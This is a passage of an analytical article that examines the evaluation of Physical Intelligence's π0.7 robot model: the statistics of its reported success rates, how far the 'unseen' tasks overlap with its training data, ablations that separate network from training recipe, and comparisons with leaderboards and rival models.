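The reported human success rate of 80.6% isn't possible with the 30 attempts described in the study, since 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. With 31 attempts, 25 successes would give 80.6%, and 169 of the 186 available points would give the reported 90.9% progress. One extra attempt is a likely explanation.

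The operators succeeded in 25 of 31 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91% for their success rate. Ai and colleagues don't report how many attempts π0.7 made. If it made 30, its interval is about 63% to 90%. The reported percentages are also consistent with just 15 attempts, for which the interval is about 55% to 93%. Even with 30 attempts, π0.7's true success rate could be roughly 20 percentage points above or below the operators'. The operators' rate is also less certain than its interval suggests, because repeated attempts by the same person tend to be alike.

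The two averages also reveal something about the failures. Because a success earns every point, the average progress $P$ depends on the success rate $s$ and the average share of points in failed attempts, $f$:

$$P = s + (1-s)f \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad f = \frac{P-s}{1-s}$$

When the operators failed, they still earned about half the points ($f = (0.909-0.806)/(1-0.806) \approx 0.53$), while π0.7 earned little more than a quarter ($f = (0.856-0.80)/(1-0.80) = 0.28$). Each had only a few failures, so this difference could be partly chance.

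The study is good evidence that π0.7 can transfer a difficult skill to a robot without recordings of that robot performing it, but weaker evidence that π0.7 matches expert operators. The operators had to use heavy arms that are hard to control remotely, so their score is a poor measure of how well a person folds a shirt by hand.

### New tasks and coaching

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which the company had collected no data. These included pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping a ruler, and scooping rice into a cooker. Ashwin Balakrishna, a researcher at the company, bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to turn a gear, which it did, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

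Longer tasks were harder. When the only instruction was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time. Ai and colleagues tested this kind of coaching on three kitchen tasks:

- loading the air fryer, with one point each for opening it, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer
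- unloading the air fryer, with one point for getting all eight fake fries out and one for putting them all on a plate
- toasting half a bagel, with seven points for steps that included turning the knob of a toaster oven and fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet

Coached versions of π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly on these tasks, which shows that π0.7 is better at carrying out unfamiliar short instructions. The person coaching supplies the plan and can react when something goes wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that π0.7 can work out how to use a toaster oven on its own.

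The wording of the instructions can greatly change the success rate. BusinessGhana reports that Lucy Shi, another researcher at the company, described an early air-fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After about half an hour of work on the explanation given to the model, the rate rose to 95%. A low score can therefore result from a bad prompt, but adjusting the prompt until a particular task works is also tuning on the test. A fair comparison would put as much effort into the prompts for π0.5 and π0.6 as into those for π0.7, and Ai and colleagues don't describe how they chose the wording for each model.

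The company then used the coaching instructions to train a high-level policy to give the steps itself. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as with coaching. Being able to replace the coach this way is a practical advantage of having a separate policy for the subtasks.

### What "unseen" means

π0.7's training data included some examples of air fryers. After a lot of searching, Ai and colleagues found two of the company's own episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer. One label describes pushing the basket in, and the other moving it to the left end of the counter. They also found recordings of a Franka arm in DROID, the public robot dataset. They describe all of these as quite different from what the robot did in the test.

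The Decoder disputes how much the air fryer task differs from the training data. In the DROID clip, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which has much the same structure as loading a sweet potato. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions also appear in the training text.

Most of the scored steps do have a close match among the known recordings.

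| Scored step | Closest known recording |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | Franka arm opening the drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | none named, though picking up objects is common in robot data |
| Put it in | Franka arm putting a bottle inside |
| Close the air fryer | the company's robot pushing the basket in |

π0.7 must still have learned something more general than the movements in these clips, such as which part of an air fryer to pull. The clips were a tiny part of the training data, and the mobile robot has different arms from the Franka, so it couldn't succeed by repeating the same joint movements. But adapting known steps to a different robot and object is less remarkable than working out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

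There may also be relevant recordings that nobody has found. Ai and colleagues write that similar appliances appear in the human video and outside datasets, and that related skills could be present under other labels or as part of other tasks. They concede that it is hard to establish what is truly new to the model. But they argue that recombining known skills is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical benefit is the same either way, because the user can ask for a new task without collecting data for it.

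If success at the air-fryer task depends on having a few similar recordings in the training data, users can't predict which other tasks will work without knowing what is in the dataset. Even the company's researchers find this difficult. They could test the dependence directly by deleting the known air-fryer recordings, retraining the model and trying the task again. This would be expensive, and the dataset could still contain relevant recordings that the search had not found.

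π0.7 is also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### Removing the most diverse data

Ai and colleagues tested whether variety in the training data helps π0.7 with new tasks. They trained one version without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. On several of the short unseen tasks, the version without the most varied data did much worse than the other version and the full model.

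The result shows that the amount of data alone can't explain how well π0.7 handles new tasks. It doesn't quite prove that variety itself is the cause, because a collection with many kinds of tasks is also more likely to contain something close to a test task, such as wiping another small object with a cloth. Removing only those close matches from the varied data would help separate the two explanations.

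All three versions used the same network, so the experiment is also clear evidence that the data affects generalisation. It can't show whether an older network would have benefited as much.

### Which comparisons isolate the architecture

None of the published comparisons changes only the network.

| Comparison with the full π0.7 | Network | Training data | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 or π0.6 | different | different | different |
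| Specialists | different | different | different |
| Version without episode metadata | same | same | different |
| Version without autonomous recordings | same | different | same |
| Version without the most diverse 20% | same | different | same |
| π0.7 run without generated images | same VLA, no world model | same | different |

The last comparison comes closest to testing the design, because it removes a whole network, the world model, from the system. It shows that the world model helps with some tasks, such as folding shirts on the UR5e arms. It doesn't test the backbone, the action expert or the history encoder.

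A comparison between π0.6 and π0.7 has two possible sources of improvement. Let $S(N,R)$ be the score of a network $N$ trained with a recipe $R$, which includes both the data and the text prompt. The total improvement is

$$S(7,7)-S(6,6) = \underbrace{S(7,7)-S(6,7)}_{\text{new network}} + \underbrace{S(6,7)-S(6,6)}_{\text{new recipe}}$$

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7, which gives $S(7,7)$, and π0.6, which gives $S(6,6)$. The missing score is $S(6,7)$, for π0.6's network trained with π0.7's recipe. It should be possible to build this model, because the speed, quality and mistake labels are ordinary text that π0.6 could take as input. Without its score, the tests don't show how much of the total difference comes from the network and how much from the recipe.

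A comparison between backbones would need strict controls. *RoboSeed* (2026), a framework for evaluating robot models, recommends keeping the training data, number of updates, batch size, optimiser, type of action expert, frozen parts and test procedure the same. It also notes that a larger backbone needs more computation per update, so equal numbers of updates don't mean equal computation.

Even so, most of the improvement over π0.6 probably comes from the recipe. The two models have the same pretrained backbone and the same size of action expert, and changing only the data or the prompt clearly affects π0.7's results. Ai and colleagues also describe their aim as a method for using more varied data, not a new architecture. But some of that method depends on the network. For instance, π0.7 couldn't use the world model without an input for subgoal images.

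### Tests outside the company

No independent test of π0.7 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Physical Intelligence listed no further study of the model on its website between the April announcement and the launch of its hosted service in October. Customers of that service have used the company's models on their own robots. The robot maker Almond spent four days developing a model that removes rough edges from metal spacers. Physical Intelligence gives no success rates for these projects, and the model behind them may not be π0.7. The customers also fine-tuned the model, so their results wouldn't show how well the general model performs.

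Outside tests of robot models exist. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a system, inspired by crowdsourced chatbot rankings, in which different laboratories compare general robot models on real robots. But testing is expensive, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* finds that it is very hard to tell which robot models are better.

NVIDIA runs RoboLab, a leaderboard for simulated tasks, and reports that its rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard included several of π0.7's predecessors and rivals, but not π0.7.

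| Model | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | agent based on a language model | 86.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | world-action model | 46.2% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | VLA | 39.9% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | world-action model | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | world-action model | 25.7% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% |

A model's type is a poor guide to its score. Praxis-1, which Runway developed from its video-generation models, scores well above π0.5, but BiMind, a VLA, scores higher still. AMP1 takes a quite different approach and leads by a wide margin, although it apparently also receives depth measurements, which most of the others don't.

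Comparisons among Physical Intelligence's own models are more informative. π0 and π0.5 started from the same PaliGemma backbone and have action experts of about the same size, yet π0.5 succeeded more than five times as often. The network changed in some ways, such as how it receives joint readings, but most of the differences were in training. This makes it more plausible that training also explains much of the improvement from π0.6 to π0.7.

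### Evidence from rival models

Other developers have found that changing only the training data can have a large effect. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), the part of the model that generates actions first learns from text and recorded motions, without images. When this stage used only recordings from real robots, the finished model succeeded in 51.0% of trials on a simulated benchmark, compared with 64.1% when it used only synthetic recordings. The later training was the same in both cases.

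Xiaomi (2026) reports a similar pattern on real robots in unfamiliar places. The company trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, then on a smaller set that included robot data. Success rates rose steadily with more of the robot-free recordings and with a larger model. A fair comparison of training and architecture therefore has to account for model size, which Physical Intelligence hasn't varied in any published test of π0.7.

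Xiaomi's model also learned new tasks faster than π0.5. With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 75% of the time across four tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. With an average of under 40 hours, the success rates were 85% and 53%. As in the comparisons between π0.7 and its predecessors, the models differ in both their networks and their pretraining data.

Some training methods work with more than one architecture. Xu and colleagues first train their model's action expert without text. They also tried this method on two other designs, and it helped in both. In one, the backbone and the expert interact in every attention layer, as in Physical Intelligence's models. In the other, the expert receives only the backbone's final layer.

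There is also evidence that performance depends on how a model uses its data, as well as on the data itself. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) describes a model with an extra network that predicts how the robot can use the objects in front of it. A version trained on the same robot data, but without the extra network or its training objective, did far worse. Because both were removed together, the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training objective.

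*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) tests architecture more cleanly by varying which backbone layers the action expert can attend to. Three versions use the same 28-layer expert, which attends to the first 28 of the backbone's 40 layers, the last 28, or 28 spread evenly through the backbone. The versions have almost the same number of parameters, so a difference in their scores would be evidence about the connection between the two networks. Physical Intelligence could run the same kind of test on π0.7.

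A separate action expert may not even be necessary. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text, motions and pictures of the future as tokens from one shared network. Its developers have published only examples of its motions, without success rates, so it doesn't yet show that a robot can work without a separate action expert. A single network of that size would also have to generate action tokens fast enough to control an arm, and slow generation was the main difficulty with π0-FAST.
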